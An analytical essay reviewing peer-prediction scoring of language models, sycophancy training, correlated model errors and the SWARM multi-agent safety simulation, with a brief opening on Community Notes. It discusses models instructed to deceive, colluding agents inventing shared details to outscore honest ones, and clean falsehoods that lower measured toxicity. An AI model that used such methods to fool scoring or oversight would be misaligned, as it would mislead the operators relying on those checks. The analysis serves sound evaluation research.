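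Researchers first designed such rules for people. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes a method for settings such as academic reviewing and online recommendations. A rater reports only an opinion, for example that a hotel is good. A program uses this opinion to estimate the chance that another rater will also call the hotel good, and pays the first rater according to how accurate that forecast is. If the other raters are honest, each rater earns the most on average by being honest too. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour.

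The program needs advance information about how raters' opinions tend to be correlated. Drazen Prelec removed this requirement in 2004 with the Bayesian truth serum, in which each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the group will answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than the group predicted.

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, illustrate the idea with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Suppose 80% of respondents wrongly say yes and expect 95% of the group to agree. The other 20% say no, but they know the mistake is common and expect 80% to say yes. On average, respondents predict that 8% of the group will say no, but 20% do.

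In Prelec's formula, a respondent's score is

log(actual share giving that answer / predicted share) − penalty for an inaccurate prediction.

The predicted share is the geometric mean of the group's predictions. With natural logarithms, those who said no score +1.11 and those who said yes score −0.28. The minority scores higher because its members knew the answer and also knew what the majority would say.

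### What the score pays for

A version for language models drops the separate prediction and uses a third model, called the expert, to make the forecasts. An answer's score is

log P(peer's answer given this answer) − log P(peer's answer).

Suppose the expert thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a peer will answer yes, then reads a participant's answer and raises the estimate to 0.8. If the peer does answer yes, the participant scores log 0.8 − log 0.5 = +0.47. If the expert had instead lowered the estimate to 0.4, the participant would score −0.22.

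A fluent answer that contains no information about the question leaves the expert's estimate at 0.5 and scores zero. A false answer usually does worse, because it leads the expert to expect the wrong thing from honest peers. Suppose two participants are each right 80% of the time, independently, on yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally likely. They agree 68% of the time, so an expert who knows this and sees one answer will put a 68% chance on the other matching it. An honest answer then scores +0.07 on average, a coin flip −0.07, and a deliberately reversed answer −0.21. Honesty reliably scores better only over many questions, since an honest answer still scores −0.45 whenever the two participants disagree.

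In practice, style may affect the score a little. When answers are long, the expert has to predict the peer's exact wording, and an answer in a similar style could make that wording easier to predict.

### Weak experts and strong participants

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) used this formula to evaluate and train language models. Participants take turns as the source, whose answer the expert reads, and the target, whose answer the expert predicts. The expert first receives three earlier questions with the participants' answers, which helps it learn how the target tends to respond. A participant's score is the sum of the formula's values over all targets and experts.

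In the paper's example, three participants explained when the best evidence rule, a legal rule about proving what a document says, doesn't apply. One of them, Eve, wrote about public records and "a mind-reading specialist". Given Eve's answer, the expert's log-probability for a peer's answer fell from −309.0 to −325.4, so Eve scored −16.4 for that pair. The figure is large because it adds up the changes across every word. Spread over 300 words, it is a drop in probability of about 5% per word.

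Eve's total was −16.7. A participant who named one exception to the rule scored 34.9, and one who chose "all of the above", which seems to be the right option, scored 33.8. The scores separated the nonsense from the sensible answers but did not rank the complete answer above the partial one.

Qiu and colleagues prove that when all participants and experts share a prior, meaning the same initial beliefs about how answers go together, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average score. The average honest score equals the mutual information between two participants' answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other and which a participant can't increase by distorting an answer. A second theorem allows priors to differ, as long as they come from the same population and don't differ too much, and there are enough participants and experts.

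To test resistance to deception, the researchers told some copies of the same model to answer honestly and others to give false but extremely convincing answers. The participants had 2 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough guide to its capability), and the experts had 135 million to 7 billion. LLM judges did worse than random guessing at telling honest participants from deceptive ones when the participants were 5 to 20 times the judges' size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert.

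Small experts often did better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a capable expert can work out the likely answer itself, so the source's answer changes its forecast little. A weak expert depends on the source, so a misleading answer lowers the source's score more.

However, the results varied with the choice of expert. When the participants were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest copy higher on 78.5% of questions. Qwen2.5-3B did so on 44.3%, worse than chance, although both a smaller and a larger Qwen expert exceeded 74%. An operator would need to test several experts on questions with known answers, as the researchers recommend.

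Detecting a model instructed to lie also differs from detecting an honest mistake. In a test on correctness, peer prediction's scores correlated with whether answers were right at 0.19 when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, and at −0.16 when it had 7 billion. An LLM judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but the comparison still favours an LLM judge when a capable one is available.

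The correlation between average scores and average accuracy across topics also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. An operator who used peer prediction to check everyday facts might therefore reward the less accurate answers.

One test used the question-answering model from Wen and colleagues' experiment. Nobody had instructed this model to lie, but it had learned to mislead people through training on approval. Small experts were again effective at distinguishing its answers from those of the model before that training.

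### Retraining a model that had learned to deceive

Qiu and colleagues also used the scores to train a model. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy from 50.80%. Then they scored several participants' answers to each question and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest, using 120,000 such pairs. The only expert was a model with 135 million parameters. The table shows the values marked on the paper's graph, which appear to be for peer prediction.

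| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after retraining | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.10% | 47.70% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.45% | 44.08% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.24% | 43.23% | 54% |

The abstract describes this as recovering most of the drop, but half to three-fifths is more precise. Accuracy hardly changed over the second half of the 6,400 retraining steps, so more of the same training would probably not have recovered the rest. Even so, the tiny expert produced a better training signal than an LLM judge with 7 billion parameters, about 50 times its size.

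### Collusion and private knowledge

The guarantee assumes that participants don't coordinate. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, varying how many were deceptive. With Mistral-7B as the expert, honest copies scored higher when one copy was deceptive, but deceptive copies scored higher when two or three were. With the 360-million-parameter expert, honest copies generally kept their advantage, although results were mixed when three were deceptive.

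These copies were separately instructed to mislead and had no joint plan. Participants who coordinated could do more damage. If they all swapped yes and no, and the expert learned to expect it, their answers would predict each other exactly as well as honest ones. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows that no equilibrium scores higher than honesty but doesn't rule out one that scores the same.

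Colluders could outscore honest participants by agreeing on a different invented detail for each question. Suppose they all cite the same made-up figure. The expert might give that figure a probability of 0.001 before reading their answers and 0.5 after reading one. The figure alone would then score log(0.5/0.001), or about +6.2, far more than the +0.47 for a helpful answer in the earlier example. This strategy falls outside the theorem, which applies only to participants who base their reports on their own answers. Copies of one model might produce the same effect without colluding, if they tend to invent the same details.

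In slides about the work, Qiu and colleagues propose making the group large and diverse so that collusion is harder, but they call this a heuristic and not a robust solution. They offer the same partial remedy for another problem, that participants have no incentive to report something nobody else knows. This may apply to a new scientific result. Even if the result is true and important, including it won't help the expert predict any peer's answer if none of those answers depend on it.

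### When most peers are wrong

Peer prediction rewards participants for reporting what they believe, which helps only if their beliefs are mostly right. Suppose the expert has learned that peers agree 80% of the time, but 80% of them wrongly answer "yes" to one question because they share a misconception. A false "yes" raises the expert's estimate of the probability that another peer answers "yes" from 0.5 to 0.8, and a true "no" lowers it to 0.2. On average, the false answer scores +0.19 and the true one scores −0.64.

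Prelec's method can sometimes find the correct answer here, as in the Philadelphia example, but only if an informed minority foresees the majority's mistake. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether groups of language models contain such a minority. They gave yes-or-no questions from four test sets to five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, and drew 25 answers from each model. They compared several ways of combining the answers, including majority voting and the "surprisingly popular" rule, which chooses the answer that gets more votes than the group predicted.

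No method consistently beat taking a single answer. On BoolQ, a set of factual questions, the surprisingly popular rule scored within about two percentage points of majority voting for every model. On questions about events after the models' training, no method did better than chance. The models were better at predicting what other models would answer than at identifying the truth, so their predictions mostly reflected the consensus.

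The most extreme result is from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where doing the opposite of the surprisingly popular rule was right 80% of the time. This is weak evidence that the rule tends to pick wrong answers in general, because the test had only 35 questions and the exam's creators had kept questions that leading models got wrong, so a method that follows models' opinions was likely to fail. An appendix contradicts the main text by crediting the rule with large gains on this exam, but the results for individual models, between 8% and 29% correct, don't support that claim.

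*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, the version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, reaches the same conclusion about asking many models. Both versions concern choosing among answers that models have already given. They don't test whether rewarding models by peer prediction makes them more honest, which can happen without making them better informed.

### Training a model against its own copies

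*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses peer prediction among copies of the same model to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user against its own knowledge. For each true-or-false question, the model received the user's opinion and produced a group of responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how many of the others would answer "true". Each response's reward was its score under the Bayesian truth serum.

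After training, the model changed 4% of its answers under pressure, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training on known correct answers gave comparable results with considerably less computation. When Mytsyk and colleagues removed the penalty for inaccurate predictions, the improvement disappeared. Without the penalty, a response can earn a higher reward for its answer by predicting that few other responses will give the same answer.

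The theory may not explain why the training worked. Mytsyk and colleagues compared four peer-prediction rules, and the two that reduced sycophancy both gave higher scores to rarer answers. Whether honesty was the highest-scoring equilibrium did not predict which rules worked. The researchers call their explanation a conjecture because they tested only four rules on one dataset.

Copies were enough for this purpose because a sycophantic model has often learned the right answer but doesn't give it. If the model has learned a falsehood, its copies have too, and a reward for honest answers will favour the falsehood. Sampling with more randomness doesn't make the answers much more independent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that raising the randomness setting from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

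Using different models might help. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, trained three small models from different families without giving them correct answers. The models answered in sequence, and each earlier answer was scored by how well it predicted the last one. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three mathematics test sets. But the training made each model more likely to give its own answers again, especially the low-scoring ones. The gains are therefore poor evidence that rewarding predictive answers improves truthfulness.

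### Populations dominated by a few models

On a platform of AI agents, most of an agent's peers may run on the same model. Suppose 90 of 100 agents run on one model that repeats a misconception, and the other ten run on four models that don't. With the expert from the earlier example, the false answer scores about +0.33 and the true one −0.78. If the operator counts each model once instead of each agent, four of the five models give the true answer, which then scores +0.19, while the false one scores −0.64.

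Counting models requires knowing which model each agent uses, and different models may still make the same mistakes. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models erred on a question from the MATH test set, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Some pairs of models also agreed more often than chance when choosing a letter after reading a string of random characters, where knowledge could not help them choose. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among models with the same developer or underlying design, and among more accurate models. More accurate models could therefore be less useful as peers for scoring each other's answers, even though they make fewer mistakes.

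An operator can add people to the group, as Qiu and colleagues suggest, or look for agreement across viewpoints, as Community Notes does. But people may use language models too. *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studies peer prediction for online workers who are supposed to label data themselves but may submit a model's answers. If two workers copy from the same model, their answers predict each other very well, so the basic formula would reward them both.

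If the operator can put the same task to the model, the score can leave out whatever the model's answer already explains:

log P(peer's answer given this answer and the model's) − log P(peer's answer given the model's).

A worker who copies the model's answer now earns zero, because the expert has already seen that answer. The correction works only if the operator correctly guesses which model the workers are using.

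## SWARM: soft quality labels in a simulated population of agents

Peer prediction scores one answer at a time. The operator of a platform with many AI agents also needs to know whether the population as a whole does more good than harm. In April 2026, Aiersilan and Savitt presented SWARM (System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems), a simulation framework meant to measure this. Its agents propose interactions to each other, such as working on a task together, and accept or refuse them. A program gives each interaction a soft label, *p*, the estimated probability that it is beneficial. It uses *p* to compute what the participants earn and how safe the system is. The experimenter can switch on rules, such as taxes or random audits, and see how these figures change.

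A probability gives more information than a pass-or-fail verdict. Interactions with *p* = 0.51 and *p* = 0.99 both pass a threshold of 0.5, although the first is 49 times as likely to be harmful. With soft labels, an operator can charge agents in proportion to the risk they create and detect a decline in average quality before any interaction fails the threshold.

### From four signals to a probability

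The program estimates *p* from four signals, each on a scale from −1 to +1: how far the task progressed, how often the agents had to redo work, how often a verifier flagged the result, and how much engagement it attracted. An interaction without rework or flags gets +1 on both of those signals. The program adds the signals up with fixed weights,

*v* = 0.4 × progress + 0.2 × rework + 0.2 × flags + 0.2 × engagement,

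and converts the sum into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*v*)).

A sum of zero gives *p* = 0.5. Since *v* stays between −1 and +1, *p* stays between 0.119 and 0.881.

Aiersilan and Savitt scripted several types of agent. Honest agents average about 0.8 on progress. Deceptive agents make almost no progress, but they keep engagement high and rework low. The table compares a deceptive agent that attracted full engagement with an honest one that had to redo its work once and attracted neutral engagement.

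| | Deceptive agent | Honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.4 × 0 = 0 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| Rework | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| Flags | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Engagement | 0.20 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, *v* | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Soft label, *p* | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The deceptive agent scores higher although it has done nothing useful. One round of rework lowers the honest agent's rework signal from +1 to −0.4, which reduces its score by 0.28, most of what it gained from its progress. An agent therefore scores better if it never looks for its mistakes, even though redoing work is often a sign of care.

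The label then determines the money. If a beneficial interaction is worth *s*⁺ to the participants and a bad one costs them *s*⁻, the expected surplus is

*S* = *p* *s*⁺ − (1 − *p*) *s*⁻.

A bad interaction also does harm *h* to everyone else, so the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*h*. In the baseline settings, *s*⁺ is 2, *s*⁻ is 1 and *h* is 2. The program therefore calculates an expected surplus of 1.31 and an expected harm of 0.46 for the deceptive agent's interaction, compared with 1.12 and 0.59 for the honest agent's. If the deceptive agent's work is worthless and harmful, the true surplus from its interaction is −1 and the true harm is 2.

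### What a clean falsehood does to the safety figures

SWARM's main safety measure, "toxicity", is the average of 1 − *p* over accepted interactions, so it estimates the share that are bad. The deceptive agent's interaction counts as 0.23 in this average, even if it is certain to be bad.

Suppose a system accepts 100 interactions like the honest agent's, and 29% turn out badly, as the label predicts. Measured and true toxicity are then both 0.29. If 20 of those interactions are replaced with ones like the deceptive agent's, all of them bad, true toxicity rises to 0.43 but measured toxicity falls to 0.28, so the deceptive interactions make the system look slightly safer.

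This is because every metric in the framework is a function of *p*, which is computed from the four signals, so any falsehood that leaves the signals clean also improves the measured safety of the whole system. The deceptive agent in the example has a progress signal of zero, but a fabricated research paper or a wrong proof looks finished, and a program that estimated progress from the text would probably record the task as complete. If all four signals were +1, the falsehood would get a label of 0.88, the highest possible.

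The same problem affects the quality gap, which is the average *p* of accepted interactions minus the average *p* of rejected ones. A negative gap is meant to show that the system is accepting worse interactions than it rejects. If a platform accepted the deceptive agent's interaction and rejected the honest agent's, the gap would be 0.77 − 0.71 = +0.06, so the operator would see no warning.

Charging agents for harm can even favour the deceiver. Each participant pays a fraction ρ of the expected harm. Leaving aside fees, transfers and reputation, an agent that receives half the surplus and pays the full charge (ρ = 1) earns 0.19 from the deceptive interaction and loses 0.03 on the honest one.

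### Adverse selection and the market for lemons

The quality gap is meant to detect adverse selection, in which a market or platform admits worse items over better ones because it can't tell them apart. The economist George Akerlof gave the standard account in 1970, using the used-car market as his example.

Suppose half the cars are good and half are lemons. A good car is worth $10,000 to its owner and $11,000 to a buyer, and a lemon is worth $5,000 to its owner and $6,000 to a buyer. Owners know which kind they have, but buyers don't, so a buyer will pay at most the average value of $8,500. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Once buyers realise this, they offer no more than $6,000, and only lemons are sold, even though a good car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

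A platform for written work can fail in the same way. If buyers can't tell careful work from fabrication, they pay an average price that doesn't cover the cost of careful work, and the careful authors leave. A reliable quality score would prevent this by letting buyers identify the good work. A score that puts the deceptive agent at 0.77 and the honest one at 0.71 may be worse than none, because it leads buyers to pay more for the deceptive agent's work.

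Aiersilan and Savitt placed GPT-4o mini in a simulated market with deceptive traders and saw something like the withdrawal Akerlof described. The model rejected about 73 of 80 possible trades. They interpret this as a rational response to the deceivers, but a model that is reluctant to trade in general would also reject most offers. A market with only honest traders would help separate the two explanations.

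Other language models have kept trading with sellers who cheat them. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied markets for credence goods, services such as car repairs where the customer depends on an expert to say what is needed. An expert who earns a bigger markup on the expensive repair has a reason to recommend it to everyone, so a wary customer would compare markups, not just prices. When GPT-5.1 agents met only once, the experts ignored these incentives when setting prices and often offered deals that would lose the customer money on average. Many of the markets broke down, and the agents generally cooperated much less successfully than people had in similar experiments.

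When the agents met repeatedly, the experts lowered their prices, the customers came back, and efficiency rose sharply. But the experts also got away with widespread fraud, because the customers seemed to look mostly at prices, and single experts attracted the vast majority of customers. Akerlof's buyers protect themselves by leaving, so an operator who counts trades can at least see the problem. Here, counting trades would have made the market look healthy despite the fraud.

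### What taxes, breakers and audits achieved

Aiersilan and Savitt ran seven scenarios, each with five random seeds (starting points for the simulation's random choices). Welfare in the table is the total the participants earned.

| Scenario | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without rules | 0.300 | 181.38 |
| Strict governance | 0.300 | 108.50 |
| Adversarial red team | 0.308 | 110.12 |
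| Threshold dancers | 0.353 | 354.80 |

Strict governance combined a 10% transaction tax, random audits of a quarter of interactions, and a circuit breaker that froze any agent whose recent toxicity exceeded 0.35. It reduced welfare by 40% and left toxicity unchanged. Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that such rules can substantially reduce welfare without making a system safer.

However, the two scenarios also differ in their payoffs. Under strict governance, a beneficial interaction yields 2.5 instead of 2, a bad one loses 1.5 instead of 1, and the harm to others is 3 instead of 2. Aiersilan and Savitt also ran a better test, which keeps the strict scenario and varies one rule at a time.

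| Rule | Settings | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction tax | 0%, 10%, 30% | 0.294, 0.300, 0.313 | 136, 109, 72 |
| Circuit breaker | 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.335, 0.300, 0.333, 0.327 | 38, 109, 144, 147 |
| Share audited | 0%, 25%, 50% | 0.299, 0.300, 0.300 | 112, 109, 107 |
| Reputation kept each round | 70%, 90%, 100% | 0.303, 0.299, 0.292 | 108, 110, 118 |

Tightening the circuit breaker from 0.80 to 0.35 lowered toxicity from 0.327 to 0.300 but also cut welfare by about a quarter. Without its breaker, the strict scenario would therefore have been more toxic than the baseline, so equal toxicity in the two doesn't show that the rules were useless.

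Tightening the breaker further, to 0.20, raised toxicity again and eliminated most of the welfare. This may be because a breaker at 0.20 would freeze typical honest agents. Aiersilan and Savitt put the average label of an honest agent at 0.742, which is a toxicity of 0.258. A breaker at 0.25 would freeze the honest agent in the earlier example, whose toxicity is 0.29, but not the deceptive one, whose toxicity is 0.23.

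Toxicity was almost the same whether audits covered none of the interactions or half of them. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that audits may already deter as much as they can at low rates, or that the penalties were too small. A simpler explanation is that most of the agents follow a script, so penalties can't change their behavior.

Agents that could respond to penalties would compare the gain from deception with the expected penalty. If a deception gains an agent 1 unit, and the operator audits a quarter of interactions and always detects deception in them, any penalty above 4 units makes deception unprofitable. If an audit detects only one deception in ten, the penalty has to exceed 40. If the auditor relies on the same four signals that produced *p*, it will miss every clean falsehood, so no penalty will be large enough to deter them.

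The transaction tax applies equally to good and bad interactions, so it gives agents no reason to improve. The welfare figures may overstate its harm, though. In a separate experiment, a 15% tax lowered welfare from 165.1 to 140.0, or almost exactly 15%. Welfare apparently excludes the tax revenue, which the operator of a real platform could spend, for instance on checking claims. In the strict scenario, a 10% tax lowered welfare by 20%, so lost revenue may not fully explain the drop there.

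Letting reputations fade made matters slightly worse, probably because honest agents then lose the trust they have earned. But if agents earn reputation through *p*, a deceptive agent with clean signals earns it too, and making reputations last longer protects both kinds of agent.

### Paying for harm

Charging agents for expected harm produced the most striking result. As ρ rose from 0 to 1, welfare fell from +262 to −68, while toxicity stayed at 0.315. Welfare fell linearly, as it would under the payoff formula if no agent changed its behaviour.

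The formula also explains why welfare became negative. Each participant pays ρ times the expected harm, so at ρ = 1 the two together pay for it twice. At ρ = 0.5 together they pay for it exactly once, and welfare was still +97. *SWARM*, the project's summary page, also describes ρ of 0.5 or more as full pricing. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a population can't afford to pay for the harm it does.

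A low ρ produces the opposite error, because the welfare measure then leaves out most of the harm to others. According to the summary page, populations with 20% honest agents had 55% higher welfare than fully honest ones. The project calls this the "purity paradox" and attributes it to how the simulation accounts for harm. The effect disappears once ρ reaches 0.5. An operator who judged a platform by its members' earnings could make the same mistake.

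Prices worked better in a companion simulation by Aiersilan and Savitt, which combined the charge with an acceptance threshold that adapted over time and used agents that could improve their quality after a rejection. Compared with a fixed threshold, toxicity fell by 34% and welfare more than doubled. This is the framework's most encouraging result for governance. But "quality" again means *p*, and a real agent that learns from rejection will raise *p* in whatever way is easiest. The chatbots that Wen and colleagues trained on human approval also learned from a score, and they became more convincing but hardly more accurate.

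### When the attackers are half the population

In the red-team scenario, four of the eight agents were adversaries. Two of these were adaptive. After the breaker froze them, they behaved well just long enough to restore their scores. After an early phase of exploitation, all interaction stopped. Toxicity was still only 0.308 because it is averaged over the interactions that took place, so the collapse did not raise it. An operator would also have to monitor the volume of interactions to detect such a collapse.

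Later runs covered 11 scenarios. According to *SWARM*, the project's package page, populations collapsed once adversaries made up somewhere between 37.5% and 50% of the agents. Adjusting the rules delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Detecting collusion, by looking for pairs of agents that act together suspiciously often, mattered most. This method has an advantage over the others in catching falsehood because coordinated agents can leave a pattern in who deals with whom even when each interaction looks fine.

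### An agent that declined in plain view

The best evidence for soft labels comes from a simulated agent that gradually stopped making an effort. Over 20 rounds and 579 interactions, it went through three phases, which Aiersilan and Savitt call farming, drifting and degraded. It cut its cost per interaction by 98% and still passed the binary checks, which were based on how many of its interactions others accepted and whether it passed a benchmark. All four continuous measures (the trend in toxicity, the quality gap, the variance of quality and the shift in its distribution) detected the decline.

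For example, suppose others accept any interaction with *p* of at least 0.5, and an agent's label slides from 0.85 to 0.55. The acceptance rate stays at 100% while average toxicity triples, from 0.15 to 0.45. An operator who saw only the verdicts would not learn of the problem until the label fell below 0.5, and would never catch an agent whose label stopped just above that threshold.

But soft labels detected the decline only because it appeared in the signals, and they help much less against an agent that fakes good work convincingly. If a different agent cut its costs by the same 98% by inventing its results, but kept its rework, flags and engagement unchanged and reported the usual progress, *p* would stay at 0.85. With no trend, added variance or shift in the distribution, the four continuous measures would detect as little as the binary checks.

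Aiersilan and Savitt also argue for soft labels using "threshold dancers", agents scripted to keep their scores just short of the level at which the breaker would freeze them. One scenario put three of them in a population with two honest agents and three cautious ones that copied their partners' behaviour. It had the highest welfare of the seven scenarios and a toxicity of 0.353, and it failed the success criteria in every run.

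The high welfare also results from leaving harm to others out of the payoffs. This scenario uses the baseline payoffs, so an average interaction at a toxicity of 0.353 brings its participants 0.94 and does 0.71 of expected harm to others, for a net benefit of 0.24. The same calculation gives 0.50 in the baseline scenario.

It is also unclear how much the agents were adjusting their behavior to stay just below the breaker's threshold. Aiersilan and Savitt's discussion puts the freezing level at a toxicity of about 0.35, but their listed settings for this scenario put it at 0.80. Since toxicity can never exceed 0.881, a breaker at 0.80 would hardly ever operate, and in the strict scenario, moving it from 0.65 to 0.80 changed nothing. The breaker may therefore not have constrained these agents. The general point still holds, because an agent that knows a threshold can aim for it. But SWARM's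 own breaker applies a threshold to a soft measure, so using soft labels doesn't by itself remove the boundary, whereas a charge that rises smoothly with 1 − *p* would.

### The missing deceivers

SWARM is meant to expose deception, but it does little testing of deceptive agents. Apart from the baseline and strict governance, only one of the seven scenarios, the misalignment sweep, lists a deceptive agent, one in a population of ten.

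Deceptive agents are also missing from the test of the weights. Aiersilan and Savitt recalculated the average label of honest and adversarial agents under three sets of weights and concluded that changing the weights doesn't change the ranking. Adversarial agents are easy to rank because they make negative progress and attract many rejections. The last two columns below add the labels the formula gives the honest and deceptive agents in the earlier example.

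| Weights (progress, rework, flags, engagement) | Honest, reported | Adversarial, reported | Honest, example | Deceptive, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.681 | 0.150 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.742 | 0.098 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 0.80, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.865 | 0.034 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

With deceptive agents included, the ranking does depend on the weights. If the other three signals share the remaining weight equally, the honest agent scores higher than the deceptive one when progress has more than half of the total weight. An operator could therefore fix this example by changing the weights, as long as agents can't fake progress.

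Two of the reported values are impossible under the published formula. If the weights add up to 1, *v* is at least −1 and no label can be lower than 0.119, yet the adversarial agents have averages of 0.098 and 0.034. An average of 0.034 would require a multiplier above 3.3 in the exponent instead of 2. Either Aiersilan and Savitt used different settings for this test or the figures are wrong. Either way, the table is poor support for the claim that the weights don't matter.

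The scale of *p* also makes toxicity hard to interpret. The summary page lists a toxicity above 0.3 as a sign of serious problems. The ungoverned baseline has a toxicity of 0.300, an ordinary honest agent about 0.26, and a flawless agent 0.119, the lowest value the formula allows. The number can be useful for comparing two runs, but a toxicity of 0.3 doesn't mean that 30% of interactions did harm.

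### Scripts and language models

Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge most of the framework's weaknesses. They call the conversion from signals to probabilities "a stark simplification", and nobody has calibrated it against human judgements. The rules for accepting an interaction are simpler than those of real platforms. The agents come from a fixed list of types and, in the main experiments, don't adapt to the governance rules. This last limit affects nearly all the results on governance, since taxes, audits and charges are supposed to work by changing behaviour.

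In Aiersilan and Savitt's experiments with language models, agents running on Llama 3.1 8B made 305 proposals, eight times as many as the scripted agents, with an average quality label of 0.752 and similar payoffs. They take this as a sign that the measurements transfer to real models. The result shows that the program can score text from a language model and get numbers in the usual range, but showing that the interactions were as good as the scripted ones would take a judgement of quality that doesn't come from the same formula.

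Another SWARM experiment tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two Anthropic models from 2024, with prompts that encouraged bad behaviour. None of the 19 statistical comparisons over 54 episodes found a significant effect after correction for multiple tests. With so few episodes, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and both models are old.

In the Claude experiment, agents instructed to be safe had slightly higher toxicity than the others. Aiersilan and Savitt attribute this to the safe agents' cautious language about monitoring and risk, which the scoring program marked lower for cooperation. The label thus depended partly on tone, and in this case it penalised agents for being careful. A population that learned from such a score would be under some pressure to sound agreeable.

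The project's later work with language models looked at deception more directly. The summary page reports that framing an agent's instructions in terms of moral duties reduced deception by 95% over 180 runs, and that deception persisted at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so these were not just occasional lapses. Whoever runs the agents can change their instructions, but the operator of an open platform usually can't control the instructions given to visitors' agents.

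### Checking the label against outcomes

The obvious fix is to calibrate *p* against past interactions whose outcomes someone has checked. If 300 of 500 interactions with *v* near 0.6 proved beneficial, the right label for that score would be 0.60, not 0.77. Toxicity would then be correct on average, at least until the mix of agents changed.

Adjusting the conversion alone would probably not stop the deceptive agent from outranking the honest one, because a curve that rises with *v* preserves the order. The operator would do better to fit the label to the four signals separately. In the example, the deceptive agent has no progress and perfect marks for everything else, while the honest one has good progress and some rework. The weighted sum hides that difference, but a model fitted to checked outcomes could learn that the deceptive agent's profile is usually bad. It could not distinguish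 a falsehood with four perfect signals from the best honest work, because both have the same profile.

Checked outcomes can also be used to estimate the rate of bad interactions directly, without *p*. If the operator checks 400 accepted interactions at random and 30% are bad, the true rate is probably within about 4.5 percentage points of that. In the earlier example, where 20 deceivers in 100 lowered measured toxicity to 0.28 while the true figure rose to 0.43, a sample of this size would almost certainly reveal the discrepancy. Audits would therefore be worth paying for as a measurement even if they didn't deter anyone.

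The project has added a measure called the illusion delta, which is the average *p* of accepted interactions minus the consistency of the agents' decisions when the simulation is repeated. It is meant to expose systems that look good but are unstable. A deceptive agent with *p* = 0.77 that makes the same decision every time has a consistency of 1 and an illusion delta of −0.23. If an honest agent with *p* = 0.71 decides differently in a fifth of the repeats, its illusion delta is about −0.09. A higher illusion delta means more illusion, so the deceptive agent appears more genuine than the honest one.

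A simulation can avoid this problem by keeping the truth separate from the score. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulated market, TruthMarketTwin, in which each seller knows the true quality of its goods and decides what quality to advertise. Buyers see the advertisement, the price, the seller's reputation and whether the goods come with a warrant, a kind of guarantee. They learn the true quality only after paying. The researchers can therefore identify even a convincing lie by comparing the advertised quality with the true quality. They can also change the market's rules to test whether the incentives lead sellers to lie.

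SWARM's designers could add a hidden true outcome of this kind to each interaction and report how far measured toxicity departs from it. This is easy in a simulation, where a program assigns the truth. On a real platform, someone has to find out the truth, and people don't always learn it by using what they were given. The buyer of a bad car will probably discover the fault by driving it, but a reader who believes a false summary of a medical trial may never learn that it was wrong.

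## Community Notes: AI-written notes and a helpfulness score

On the social network X, volunteers check posts through Community Notes, a programme that began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note with a link to a source, and other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. If the ratings meet certain conditions, the note appears beneath the post for everyone. Meta, YouTube and TikTok have adopted or tested similar systems.

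Most raters can't easily check whether a note is true. X therefore uses a note's appeal to people who usually disagree with each other as a proxy for its quality. As in peer prediction, the calculation doesn't use a correct answer.

### How X calculates helpfulness

A program codes the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts each one with the formula

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

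The program chooses the values that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings, and recalculates them every hour. It infers raters' viewpoints from who agrees with whom, without being given their politics, and in practice negative values correspond to left-leaning raters and positive values to right-leaning ones, as Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*.

*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the current conditions for showing a note. Its helpfulness must be at least 0.40, its viewpoint must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must pass further checks, such as a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. A note's status can change for two weeks after it is written, then becomes permanent.

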